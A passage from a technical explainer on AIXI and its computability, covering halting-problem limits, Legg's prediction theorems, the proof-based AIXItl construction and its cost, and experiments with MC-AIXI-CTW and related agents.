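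But an existence proof needs only one good prior. Suppose some program generates the percepts of the real world, and a prior gives that program 99 per cent of the weight. For any goal with values between 0 and 1 that has an optimal policy under this prior, the Bayes-optimal agent then comes within about 0.01 of the best achievable value in the real world. The goal can be making paperclips or anything else the agent's utility function can express. Dependence on the prior therefore doesn't refute the claim that a definable, highly capable agent exists for each such goal. But this agent is capable because its prior already contains an almost complete description of the world, whereas AIXI was supposed to succeed by learning from scratch.

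## Why can no program be AIXI?

No program can compute exactly the sum of program weights in AIXI's formula. Some of the programs in the sum run for a very long time before they return the next percept, others run forever without returning it, and no general method can tell the two kinds apart.

### The halting problem inside the formula

The halting problem is the task of telling which programs eventually stop, and Turing proved that no program can do it. Suppose a program H could. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, stopping if H predicts that D will run for ever and running for ever if H predicts that D will stop. H would be wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

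The same difficulty affects Solomonoff's prior M(x), the probability that a random program's output begins with the string x. One can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add each program's weight to the total once it prints x. Suppose that after a million steps, programs with a total weight of 0.30 have printed x, programs with a weight of 0.60 have printed something else, and the remaining 0.10 have printed too little to tell. M(x) then lies between 0.30 and 0.40. More running time may narrow this range but never reduces it to a single value, because some of the undecided programs will never print anything more.

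Excluding the programs that get stuck would help, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can determine which ones they are, so AIXI's mixture has to include them all.

### A program that keeps revising its guess

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and logicians rank them in the *arithmetical hierarchy*. A program that prints a guess and may later replace it can illustrate the hierarchy's levels.

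If a problem is computable, a program can print one correct answer and stop. For the halting problem, a program can start with the guess "runs for ever", run the program in question, and change the guess to "stops" if that program stops. The guess changes at most once, but while it is "runs for ever", we can't in general tell whether it is final. For a limit-computable problem, the program may change its guess any finite number of times before it settles on the right answer.

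Some questions are harder still, such as whether a program will keep printing symbols forever. One could guess "yes" whenever a new symbol appears and "no" during each long silence, but if the program does print forever, the guess may never settle. No other computable procedure always settles on the right answer either. That would require an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts. One could start with "yes", ask the oracle whether the program will ever print a first symbol, then a second, and so on, and change the guess to "no" if the answer is ever no. The guess would then change at most once.

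When the answer is a number, the guesses are estimates. Estimates of M(x) only rise, since each program that prints x adds to the total. A prediction is harder to estimate because it is a ratio, M for the longer string divided by M for the shorter, and the estimates of both rise. If they start at 0.1 and 0.2, the estimated probability is 0.5. If the second then rises to 0.4, the probability falls to 0.25, and if the first later reaches 0.3, it climbs to 0.75. Leike and Hutter proved that these predictions are limit computable and that no program can approach them only from below or only from above. They also showed that, for at least one universal machine, leaving out the programs that get stuck gives a prior that is not even limit computable, because calculating it requires knowing which programs print for ever.

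### Ties between actions

The value of each action open to AIXI is also limit computable, so a program can produce estimates that converge to it. Choosing the best action is harder. If action A is worth 0.62 and action B is worth 0.60, A stays ahead once both estimates are within 0.005 of the true values. But if both are worth exactly 0.60, the estimates may keep overtaking each other, and the program may keep switching between the actions forever. It can't detect the tie, because as far as it can tell from the estimates, the true values might still differ by a trillionth.

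The problem disappears if the agent may choose an action slightly worse than the best. Suppose the program keeps its current choice until another action's estimate is more than 0.01 higher. Once every estimate is within 0.002 of the truth, it switches only to actions that are better by more than 0.006, so it can switch only a few more times before settling on an action worth at most 0.01 less than the best. Small losses at successive steps add up, so the margin at each step has to be smaller than the acceptable total loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, a margin of 0.0001 at each step keeps the agent's value within 0.01 of AIXI's.

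This is why a program can settle on a policy whose value is as close to AIXI's as one likes. Leike and Hutter showed that the gap can shrink towards zero as the agent takes more actions, at any computable rate.

Ties are a problem even for an agent that knows its environment, as the table shows. The table's first row assumes a computable environment that never stops producing percepts.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin of optimal |
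|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

Leike and Hutter's abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable, but their theorems prove this only for a related agent that is optimal in a specially built environment and has a fixed rule for ties. In a simplified version of that environment, button B is worth 1. Button A is worth 1/2 if a certain program prints a first symbol, another 1/4 if it prints a second, and so on. The two buttons tie exactly when the program prints for ever, so an agent that favours A in ties would have to know whether it does, while an agent that favours B could press B every time. The theorems leave open whether AIXI's own exact choices are this hard to compute, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says more cautiously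 that they "may be".

Leike and Hutter proved that exact AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines its prior. For one specially built machine, even an agent within 1/9 of optimal would have to solve the halting problem. The prior on that machine gives a large weight to an environment with two buttons. One button gives a reward of 1/2 forever, and the other gives 1 forever if a certain program halts and 0 if it doesn't.

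These results also depend on the definition of value over an endless life. Hutter's 2005 definition in effect counted only the rewards in histories that continue for ever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues for ever without further reward. Under the 2005 definition, the agent chooses the 0.01. That definition also makes the agent harder to approximate, because one has to know which programs print for ever. For some priors, even an agent within a fixed margin of optimal is not limit computable. The definition that Leike and Hutter use avoids both problems by counting every reward the agent receives.

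### No warning when the guess is wrong

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. A version of AIXI that is optimal to within a fixed margin meets this standard, but the standard is weak. Someone who stops a program that approximates this version gets a guess with no bound on its error, however long the program has run. No program could supply guaranteed error bounds that shrink to zero, because one could then wait until the bound was small enough, and the quantity being estimated would be computable after all.

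An agent also has to act at some point. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma for predictors. If a program decides when to stop revising and use the current guess, the procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and no such predictor learns every computable sequence. If no program can make that decision, computation cannot reach the ideal in any useful sense.

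One standard defence of the universal prior is that priors based on different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that this defence fails for computable approximations. Each approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. They may then disagree for ever, and more shared evidence can increase their disagreement.

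### Every computable predictor has a blind spot

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor, whatever its design, can learn every computable pattern. His argument is similar to Turing's. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs the predictor on the sequence so far, prints the opposite of its guess, and repeats. The program's output is a computable sequence, and the predictor is wrong about every bit of it.

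For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when the two are level. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. Its next guess is 1, so the next bit is 0. The counts are now level, so it guesses 0 and the next bit is 1. The sequence is 101010…, an obvious pattern, but this predictor gets every bit wrong. A better predictor would learn this sequence but fail on another one.

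Making the predictor random doesn't help much. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), notes that the other program can estimate the chance of each guess and print the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than tossing a coin. The argument fails for Solomonoff's predictor only because that predictor is not computable. No program can print the opposite of the predictor's guesses, so the predictor doesn't have to learn that sequence.

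Leike and Hutter use a similar argument to prove that AIXI is not computable. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's choices. An environment could then run that program and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the first departure. This environment would be computable, so it would have some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. As the zeros accumulate, AIXI learns to predict them, and the expected value of its own policy falls towards 0. The expected value of departing from that policy never falls below w, because this environment has predicted every percept correctly. However small w is, departing eventually becomes the better choice, so AIXI would have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

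The same problem arises for more powerful predictors. Sterkenburg points out that a predictor that learns every limit-computable sequence cannot itself be limit computable, and that the same argument applies at every higher level of the computability hierarchy. For agents, a reflective oracle partly avoids the problem by letting a variant of AIXI be at the same level as the environments it considers.

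### How complex a strong predictor must be

No program can learn to predict every computable sequence, so Legg asked what it takes to learn all the simple ones, meaning those that some program of at most n bits prints. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

For every n, some program learns all these sequences. It contains a number, h, which is how many programs of at most n bits print for ever. Before each prediction, it runs all the programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed far enough, then predicts what one that matches the data printed next. The wait always ends because h of the programs print for ever. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor is a fixed amount of code. But no program can calculate h for every n, so someone would have to supply it.

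Legg also proved that a predictor must be at least about n bits long to learn every sequence that has a program of at most n bits. Suppose a predictor is 500 bits long, and the code that reverses its guesses takes another 100. Together they form a 600-bit program for a sequence that the predictor never learns. Solomonoff's predictor can be defined in one line, but a computable predictor that covers a wide range of sequences has to be long.

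Beyond a certain n, such predictors still exist, but nobody can prove that a particular program is one. Suppose a program searched all possible proofs until it found one that some predictor learns every sequence up to n bits, and then printed that predictor. The search program would need only a fixed amount of code plus the few bits it takes to write down n. For large n, it would describe the predictor in far fewer bits than Legg's other theorem allows, so no such proof can exist. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of machine and axioms.

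Both theorems apply to agents as well, because an agent has to predict its rewards. In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg asked whether practical versions of AIXI were so much weaker than the original because researchers had missed something or because of a fundamental limit. The theorems show that there is such a limit, but it may matter little in practice, because the sequences responsible for it take extraordinarily long to compute. Legg proved that one short program learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can print within 2^n steps, at least from some point on. The short program is hopelessly slow, since predicting the 101st symbol can take more than 10^60 steps, but it is not hard to analyse. If the real world takes few enough steps to compute, a simple program could in principle learn it.

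### What this means for the existence proof

AIXI is therefore definable but not computable, and its definition alone does not show that any program is nearly as capable. One could run a program that stops revising its guess after a fixed time, but AIXI's optimality implies nothing about how good that agent is. Genewein and colleagues note that the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence is uncomputable too, so no general procedure can calculate exactly how far a given program falls short.

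The proof that AIXI is uncomputable does not depend on what the rewards are for, so it applies equally to every goal. Showing that a capable program exists for any of these goals requires a separate argument, such as Hutter's for AIXItl.

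## What does the computable version AIXItl prove?

AIXItl is a program that, by one particular measure, does at least as well as every program in a large class, whatever the rewards are for. The t and l in its name stand for limits on computing time and program length.

The most direct way to make AIXI computable is to keep its formula but include only environment programs that have at most l bits and return each percept within t steps. The sum is then finite, and no program in it can run forever. Hutter considered this design first and judged it practically useless. It outperforms only agents that search every possible future by brute force, and a chess player that does this in a reasonable time plays very badly. Hutter therefore limited the policies instead of the environments, so that the agents used for comparison would include programs that take clever shortcuts.

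### Programs that rate themselves

Each candidate in AIXItl is a program that reads the history and outputs an action and a numerical rating. The rating is an estimate of the reward to expect, under AIXI's mixture of environments ξ, if that program chose every action from now on.

The designer chooses l, t, a system of logic and a maximum proof length of P bits. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Go through every string of P bits and check whether it encodes a proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
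2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for up to t computing steps. If a program doesn't finish in time, give it a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest rating, receive the next percept, and go back to stage 3.

A program p never overrates itself if, for every possible history h,

$$w_p(h) \le V_\xi^p(h),$$

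where w is the rating and V is the value of following p from h onwards. Hutter calls such a program a valid approximation.

Stages 1 and 2 happen only once. Control can pass from one program to another at every step, so a program has to cope with histories it would not have produced itself. Hutter points out that this can be hard, just as a chess player who takes over someone else's game halfway through may not be able to continue the strategy. Changing players between games is not a problem.

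### Why the ratings need proofs

Without the first stage, AIXItl would follow whichever program printed the highest rating for itself. A program only a few bytes long could print "press A" and a rating of a trillion at every step. AIXItl can't check that rating against the program's true value, because the true value is uncomputable. Testing the program would mean giving it control, which might do irreversible damage.

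A proof avoids this difficulty because it can show that an estimate is not too high without establishing the true value. If rewards are never negative, one can run environment programs in parallel and add up the rewards from those that have responded so far. This total can only rise, so it is always a lower bound on the true value. For this to work, Hutter leaves the weights of the environment programs unscaled, as in AIXI's formula.

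A program can also check its own rating. At each step it searches for a proof that the rating is not too high, and it prints a rating of 0 if it finds none. It is then easy to prove from the program's code that its rating is never too high.

Suppose AIXItl has to choose among four programs, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Program | True value | Rating | Proof of at most P bits |
|---|---|---|---|
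| Bad player, inflated rating | 0.10 | 1.00 | None, because the rating is too high |
| Good player, cautious rating | 0.90 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Average player, accurate rating | 0.50 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Best player, accurate rating | 0.95 | 0.90 | None, because the shortest proof is too long |

The proofs exclude both the bad player and the best one. AIXItl follows the average player because the good player's rating is too low.

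### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter's optimality theorem covers every program that has at most l bits, takes at most t computing steps per action, and has a proof of at most P bits that it never overrates itself. AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any such program. By Hutter's definition, this means that AIXItl's rating is at least as high as the other program's after every history. This holds because the other program is on AIXItl's list, and AIXItl always uses the highest rating on the list.

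The theorem therefore compares ratings, not rewards. A listed program that kept control would receive at least its rating on average, but it may lose control to another program. Suppose program A begins a two-step project that gives a reward of 0.9 on completion, and rates itself 0.9. At the second step A would finish the project, but its rating falls to 0, which is allowed because ratings may be too low. Program B would drop the project for an immediate reward of 0.1, and rates itself 0.1. AIXItl starts the project, switches to B and receives 0.1. Neither program overrated itself, and the theorem holds at both steps.

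A stricter condition would close this gap. If no program's rating, with the time limit taken into account, ever exceeded the expected sum of its next reward and its next rating, then AIXItl's own expected reward could never fall below its rating. The proof works backwards from the last step, as expectimax does.

Hutter acknowledges that some programs may act well but take unreasonably long to justify a high rating. He doubts that a policy above a certain complexity could be good without some process of justification, but accepts that this process may not yield a usable estimate of value. Other programs may never overrate themselves, but the proof of this may be very long or may not exist.

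The theorem also doesn't show that any program on the list is capable. Hutter concludes only that if some program outperforms human intelligence and has a suitable rating and proof, AIXItl will outperform human intelligence too, though its computing time will be greater by a very large factor.

AIXItl's code is short, because it consists of a fixed text and the three limits. Writing down l = 1,000, t = 1 billion and P = 10,000 takes about 54 bits. By Legg's theorem, such a short program must fail to learn some fairly simple sequences, such as the one in which each term is the opposite of what AIXItl predicts. No rival on the list could predict that sequence by simulating AIXItl either, because running AIXItl takes far longer than t steps.

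### The cost

There are about 2^l programs of at most l bits, and each may run for t steps, so AIXItl needs on the order of t · 2^l computing steps for every action. If l is 1,000 bits (125 bytes), 2^l is about 10^301. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe could have performed about 10^120 operations in its whole history. Running each program for just one step would take about 10^181 times as many. Even with t = 1, 10^120 operations would be enough for a single action only if l were at most 398 bits, or just under 50 bytes.

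The initial search for proofs takes even more steps, on the order of P² · 2^P. P has to be larger than l because a proof about a program must at least specify the program. With P = 2,000, the search takes about 5 × 10^608 steps. If t is a billion, AIXItl would have to choose roughly 10^298 actions before it had spent as many steps on acting as on the search.

Hutter suggests replacing blind enumeration with better theorem provers or genetic algorithms, but expects that removing the factor 2^l without losing generality will be very difficult.

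AIXI's definition ignores computation time, which matters in codebreaking. In the RSA cipher, anyone who can factor a public number can read the messages. "Factor the number, then decrypt" is a short program, so AIXI would need very little experience to find it. AIXItl, however, has to do the factoring within its time limits. Hutter notes that a long enough initial search would find the factors, but that it would take impractically long.

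### Any reward that is not negative

The algorithm does not depend on what the rewards are for. They arrive as part of the percepts, and the proofs concern their expected sum. If one person gives AIXItl a reward of 1 for winning at chess and another gives it 1 for losing, both can use the same code, list of programs and limits, and the theorem applies to both. The existence result for computable agents therefore holds for every reward that the construction allows.

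The main restriction is that rewards can't be negative. If they could be, a rating of 0 for a program that runs out of time might be too high, and running more environment programs could lower an estimate as well as raise it. Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, notes that AIXI itself doesn't need this restriction and considers it easy to remove. Adding a constant to every reward makes them all positive but, as with AIXI, may change which policy is best.

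The construction also works for an agent with a fixed last step and a non-negative, computable utility function on histories. Goals about the world are harder to include, because a program must be able to compute the right utility function, or at least approach it from below.

### When no program has a proof

Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes a universal machine on which AIXItl's list is empty, however large the three limits are. Suppose the proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Let q be a program that searches everything these axioms imply for a contradiction and stops only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, q never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no proof from the axioms can show that it never stops.

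Before each program's kth action, Leike's machine runs q for k steps. If q has stopped, the machine prints a rating of 2, which is always too high because values cannot exceed 1. q never stops, so the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But a proof that some program never overrates itself on this machine would prove that q never stops, so no such proof exists. Even a program that always rates itself 0 fails the test. Stronger axioms don't solve the problem in general, because the same construction works for any system of logic that can't prove its own consistency.

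This machine is as contrived as the ones used to construct the dogmatic prior, and an existence proof can use a better one. The result still shows that AIXItl's designer has to choose suitable axioms as well as a suitable prior.

Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* states that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's as t and l grow, while Leike's thesis denies this. The thesis holds P, the limit on proof length, fixed. Only finitely many programs have a proof of at most P bits, so beyond some point raising t and l adds no programs to the list. In a later paper, Hutter lets P grow too and expects convergence "in some sense". The argument is that one can stop the lower-bound calculation described above after any number of steps, prove that the result is not too high, and get as close to the best value as one likes by allowing more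 steps. This argument is convincing for an ordinary machine, but it fails on Leike's machine even if all three limits grow.

### Simpler proofs that a program exists

Leike's thesis calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated". A program whose guesses settle on a nearly optimal policy already exists, so an agent can run it for a fixed time and act on its latest guess. This agent is computable and approaches AIXI as that time increases, but at any given time limit it has no guarantee like AIXItl's.

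Another result in the thesis is a stronger existence claim with a simple proof. For any margin, however small, some computable policy achieves a value within that margin of AIXI's. The policy stores AIXI's choices for the first steps in a table and can take any actions afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the steps after the 459th carry less than 1 per cent of the weight, so a table covering 459 steps brings the policy within 0.01. If there are only two possible percepts, the table has about 1.5 × 10^138 entries. It is finite, so a program that contains it exists, although no general procedure can fill it in with certainty.

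The table works for every reward that AIXI accepts, including negative ones, and needs no proofs. An inevitablist whose claim covers every possible program therefore can't dismiss AIXI by pointing out that it is uncomputable. AIXItl adds an explicit algorithm that someone could code today, whereas nobody knows what the table contains.

### Other computable designs

Katayama returns to Hutter's first idea of restricting the environment programs, but doesn't limit their length. The agent considers only programs in a language where every program is sure to finish, such as a typed lambda calculus. Infinitely many programs remain, but their weights shrink quickly. If rewards add up to at most 1, then once the agent has run programs with 99.9 per cent of the total weight, the rest can change the unscaled value of an action by at most 0.001. A program can therefore calculate the value of every action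 to any precision.

Exact ties would still keep the program comparing digits for ever. Katayama prevents them by subtracting tiny random amounts from the prior weights, which makes the agent's choices computable with probability 1. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't affect these choices, so negative rewards cause no difficulty. The title describes the agent as more powerful than AIXItl, but the comparison is with a version that limits environment programs, not the version in Hutter's theorem. To make the agent computable, the language has to leave out some computable environments. Katayama thinks this is acceptable because it is unreasonable to expect the world to finish an arbitrarily long computation between one action and the next percept.

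The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, gives slow programs less weight. Each doubling of a program's running time roughly halves its weight, so a program that takes a million steps gets about a millionth of the weight of a one-step program of the same length. This makes the prior computable to any precision, because after a million steps the programs that have not yet responded can contribute only about a millionth of the total. Under Solomonoff's prior, their share may never shrink to zero. An agent that plans with the speed prior can use the same rewards as AIXI and calculate nearly optimal actions, but it assumes that the world is probably quick to compute. It is also impractical, since Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) proved that neither Schmidhuber's speed prior nor their own variant is computable in polynomial time.

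Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, uses proofs to change its own code. It starts with any program for choosing actions and runs a proof search alongside it. The axioms describe the hardware, the code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function of the designer's choice. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite would bring more expected utility than searching further, the machine carries out the rewrite. A rewrite can replace the proof search itself, whereas AIXItl runs a fixed proof search once. Given the axioms, each rewrite is the best choice at that moment. If no rewrite can be proved useful, however, the machine keeps running its initial program, so it is not guaranteed to become more capable.

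## What have working approximations of AIXI achieved?

Several programs modelled on AIXI have run on ordinary computers. The best known, MC-AIXI-CTW, was not given the rules of any task, but it learned simplified poker, tic-tac-toe and several small mazes almost perfectly, and played a passable game of Pac-Man. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, January 2011) describes the program. It keeps AIXI's division into prediction and planning but replaces both parts with methods a workstation can run.

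### A mixture of trees

MC-AIXI-CTW encodes every action, observation and reward as a string of bits, and predicts each percept one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, a tiny special case of the programs AIXI would include. A suffix tree checks the most recent bits, starting with the last one, and follows them to a branch that holds a probability for the next bit. MC-AIXI-CTW learns this probability by counting. If visits to a branch have been followed by a 0 *a* times and by a 1 *b* times, it predicts a 1 with probability (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1). That gives 1/2 before any data and 5/6 after two 1s and no 0s.

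Suppose the commuter's bus is late, punctual, late, punctual and late on five mornings, and a tree may use at most the previous morning as context. Only two trees are then possible. The first keeps a single set of counts for all mornings, and the second keeps separate counts for mornings after a late bus and mornings after a punctual one. The first morning has no predecessor, so it serves only as context. The first tree gives the other four mornings a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/128, and the second gives them 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/64, which is six times as much. If both trees started with equal weight, the second now has a weight of 6/7, and the mixture predicts a punctual bus next with probability 11/14, or about 79 per cent.

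The number of possible trees grows extremely fast with the number of past bits they can use. There are 5 trees for two bits, 26 for three, 677 for four and about 10^181 for ten. Veness and colleagues used 96 bits for most tasks, which gives a number of trees with about 10^28 digits. Each tree's starting weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe its shape, much as in the universal prior.

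Context tree weighting, a method that Willems and colleagues published in 1995, averages all these trees exactly without listing them. It stores counts for every recent pattern of bits that has occurred, and combines them with the rule

$$P_n = \tfrac{1}{2} K_n + \tfrac{1}{2} P_{n0} P_{n1}.$$

Here n is a pattern of recent bits, and K_n is the probability that a single count gives to all the bits that have followed it. P_n0 and P_n1 are the mixtures for the two patterns that extend n one bit further back. The first term covers trees that stop at n, and the second covers trees that look at least one bit further back. At the maximum depth, P_n equals K_n.

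The multiplication avoids evaluating each combination of trees separately. If 26 trees could continue each of the two longer patterns, multiplying one sum of 26 terms by the other covers all 676 combinations, and adding the tree that stops at n makes 677. A new bit affects only the patterns that match the recent history, one for each depth from 0 to the maximum, so with 96 bits the program updates 97 sets of counts. The computation needed for each prediction is therefore proportional to the depth, while the computation needed to evaluate the trees one by one would grow roughly as 2^(2^D) for depth D.

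To turn this into a model of an environment, Veness and colleagues gave each bit of the percept its own mixture. The recent bits include actions, but the program doesn't predict them. Veness and colleagues proved that if the environment follows fixed rules that depend only on a limited number of recent steps, and the trees look back far enough, the total expected squared error after n steps grows no faster than the logarithm of n, so the average error per step shrinks to zero. The proof uses the same Bayesian argument as the bound on Solomonoff's errors. That argument works for any mixture that contains a good enough model.

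### Sampling the future

AIXI's planner considers every possible future. In tic-tac-toe there are 9 actions and 19,683 ways to fill in the board, counting impossible ones, so a program that looked nine moves ahead without knowing the rules would have to consider about 10^47 sequences of moves and boards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

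Each simulated future starts from the present history. The program alternates between picking an action and drawing a percept at random according to its mixture of trees. When it reaches a situation that no earlier simulation has visited, it records that situation and takes random actions up to the horizon. It then uses the rewards to update its running averages for every situation along the path.

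In situations it has visited before, it tries each action once and after that picks the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat{V}(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C \sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

The first term is the average total reward simulations obtained after taking action a at history h. It is scaled by the number of steps left, m, and the range of possible rewards, from α to β. The second term is a bonus for actions that few simulations have tried. T(h) is the number of visits to h, T(ha) is the number of those visits followed by a, and C sets the size of the bonus.

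Suppose C is 1 and the program has visited a situation 100 times. Action A has a scaled average of 0.6 from 90 trials, and action B has 0.5 from 10 trials. With their bonuses added, A scores 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83 and B scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the next simulation tries B. B's bonus shrinks with more trials, and if B keeps doing worse, most simulations go back to A. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values that a full search would give for the same mixture and horizon.

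The horizon was between 2 and 12 steps, depending on the task. An agent with such a short horizon will often miss the benefit of exploring, because it comes after the horizon ends. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions, which AIXI would not do, and made them less frequent over time. In Pac-Man, almost every action was random at first, and about 37 per cent still were after 100,000 steps.

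### One program, nine tasks

Eight of the nine test tasks were small enough for near-optimal play. In the corridor, the agent searches for the rewarding cell among four that look identical. In the cheese maze, a mouse can see only which neighbouring cells are walls. In Tiger, one of two doors hides gold worth 10 points, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, with 85 per cent accuracy. Extended Tiger raises the gold to 30 points and adds a chair. The agent can hear the tiger only while seated and has to stand up before opening a door.

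The grid task has 16 identical-looking cells with a reward in one corner. The tic-tac-toe opponent moves at random. The rock-paper-scissors opponent does too, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting, and the opponent plays a game-theoretically optimal strategy.

For each task, the table gives the resources that Veness and colleagues found sufficient for optimal or nearly optimal play, and the average reward per step over 5,000 steps without random exploration. The last column gives the highest possible average for tasks where it is easy to work out from the rules.

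| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Average reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | – |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | – |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | – |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
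| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The Tiger score is above the long-run maximum because of luck, since a few more or fewer encounters with the tiger change the average noticeably. The rock-paper-scissors result is more impressive than it looks, because the agent has to discover that losing in a particular way is useful. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, which takes three rounds and breaks even on average, and then to play paper, which is certain to win. This earns an average of one point every four rounds.

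Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other general learning algorithms. U-Tree builds a single tree of situations and splits a branch when a statistical test finds a difference in future reward. Active-LZ uses a prediction method based on data compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task in the comparison. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and could not run tic-tac-toe in reasonable time because it has to go through every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well on most tasks but was slow to run. The comparison with U-Tree is less certain because no public version existed, so Veness and colleagues had to write their own and make many of the design choices themselves.

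They also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tries each action followed by random ones. On seven tasks the average reward fell by at most 0.05, but on Extended Tiger it fell from 3.97 to −0.97. Most of the tasks therefore tested the program's ability to learn an accurate model more than its ability to plan.

Veness and colleagues used the same code to learn every task. Between tasks, they changed the environment, its rewards, and the number of bits for actions and percepts. They also chose the tree depth, horizon and exploration schedule separately for each task, so some human judgement went into each result. But the learning and planning methods contained nothing specific to any task, and the program predicted reward bits in the same way as any other bits.

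The program could not store negative rewards, so Veness and colleagues added a constant to make them all non-negative. This can change which action is best for AIXI, but not for the program, because its probabilities from context tree weighting always add up to one and every plan covers the same number of steps.

The ninth task, a version of Pac-Man, has about 10^60 underlying states and no known optimal strategy. The agent observed only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, a rough smell of food, and whether a power pill was active. Its play improved with experience and with more simulations per action. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors.

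### How much narrower than AIXI

Each step of Pac-Man takes 26 bits, so a suffix tree that predicts from the last 96 bits uses fewer than four steps of history. AIXI would soon learn an environment that gives a reward on every thousandth step, because a very short program can describe it. A 96-bit suffix tree can't learn this pattern, because the recent history may look the same at step 500 as at step 999. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their program to handle real images or sound.

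Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms are guaranteed to get closer to AIXI with more computation. Running more simulations doesn't do this for MC-AIXI-CTW, because it only brings the agent closer to the best plan for its mixture of trees. Getting closer to AIXI would also require adding hypotheses. This is easy in principle, since two mixtures can be averaged to form a larger one. If each gets half the weight, the larger mixture always gives the data at least half the probability that the better of the two does. But it is hard to find another large class of hypotheses that a program can average quickly.

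MC-AIXI-CTW takes its overall design from AIXI, along with a mathematical reason to expect good predictions in suitable environments. Its speed comes from a data compression method and a search method that was already successful in computer Go, and it explores on a schedule that people set by hand. The experiments are good evidence that averaging hypotheses and planning with the average can work, but they don't test the universal prior, because the program doesn't use it.

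### Changing only the goal

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) give the most direct demonstration that one can replace the goal in running code. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, they tested several relatives of AIXI in mazes where a dispenser gives 100 points with some probability, and an agent loses 1 point for each move and 10 for bumping into a wall. All the agents planned with Monte Carlo tree search.

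Some of these agents were not designed to seek the dispenser's reward. A knowledge-seeking agent values percepts by how much they reduce its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. In the implementation, it differs from the AIXI approximation only in its utility function. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. The reward-seeking agent tends to stay at a good dispenser once it finds one, sometimes without having found the best.

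Two other agents sought percepts to which their models assigned low probability. When such an agent knew everything about the maze except the dispenser's location, it stayed at the dispenser after finding it, as a reward seeker would, but it did so because the random payouts were the only remaining source of surprise.

One of these utility functions is unbounded, which led to a practical version of the theoretical problem with unbounded utility. The rule for choosing which future to sample divides by the range of possible rewards, so the programmers had to pick an arbitrary upper limit on reward.

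### When the planner is the weak part

The main experiments of Aslanides and colleagues used a 10-by-10 maze and averaged results over 50 runs per agent. The discount factor was 0.99, but the planner looked only six steps ahead, which covers about 6 per cent of the total discount weight. Several results reflect this short planning horizon more than they reflect the theory of AIXI.

One experiment gave the reward-seeking agent two sets of hypotheses. In the first, it knew the layout of the maze and was unsure only where the dispenser was. In the second, it was unsure about the contents of every tile. It earned significantly more reward with the second, despite starting with less information. Aslanides and colleagues explain that it had more to learn, so it explored more and got stuck less often. An ideal Bayesian planner can't do worse on average when given correct extra information, so the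 agent's limited search must be at least partly responsible for the result.

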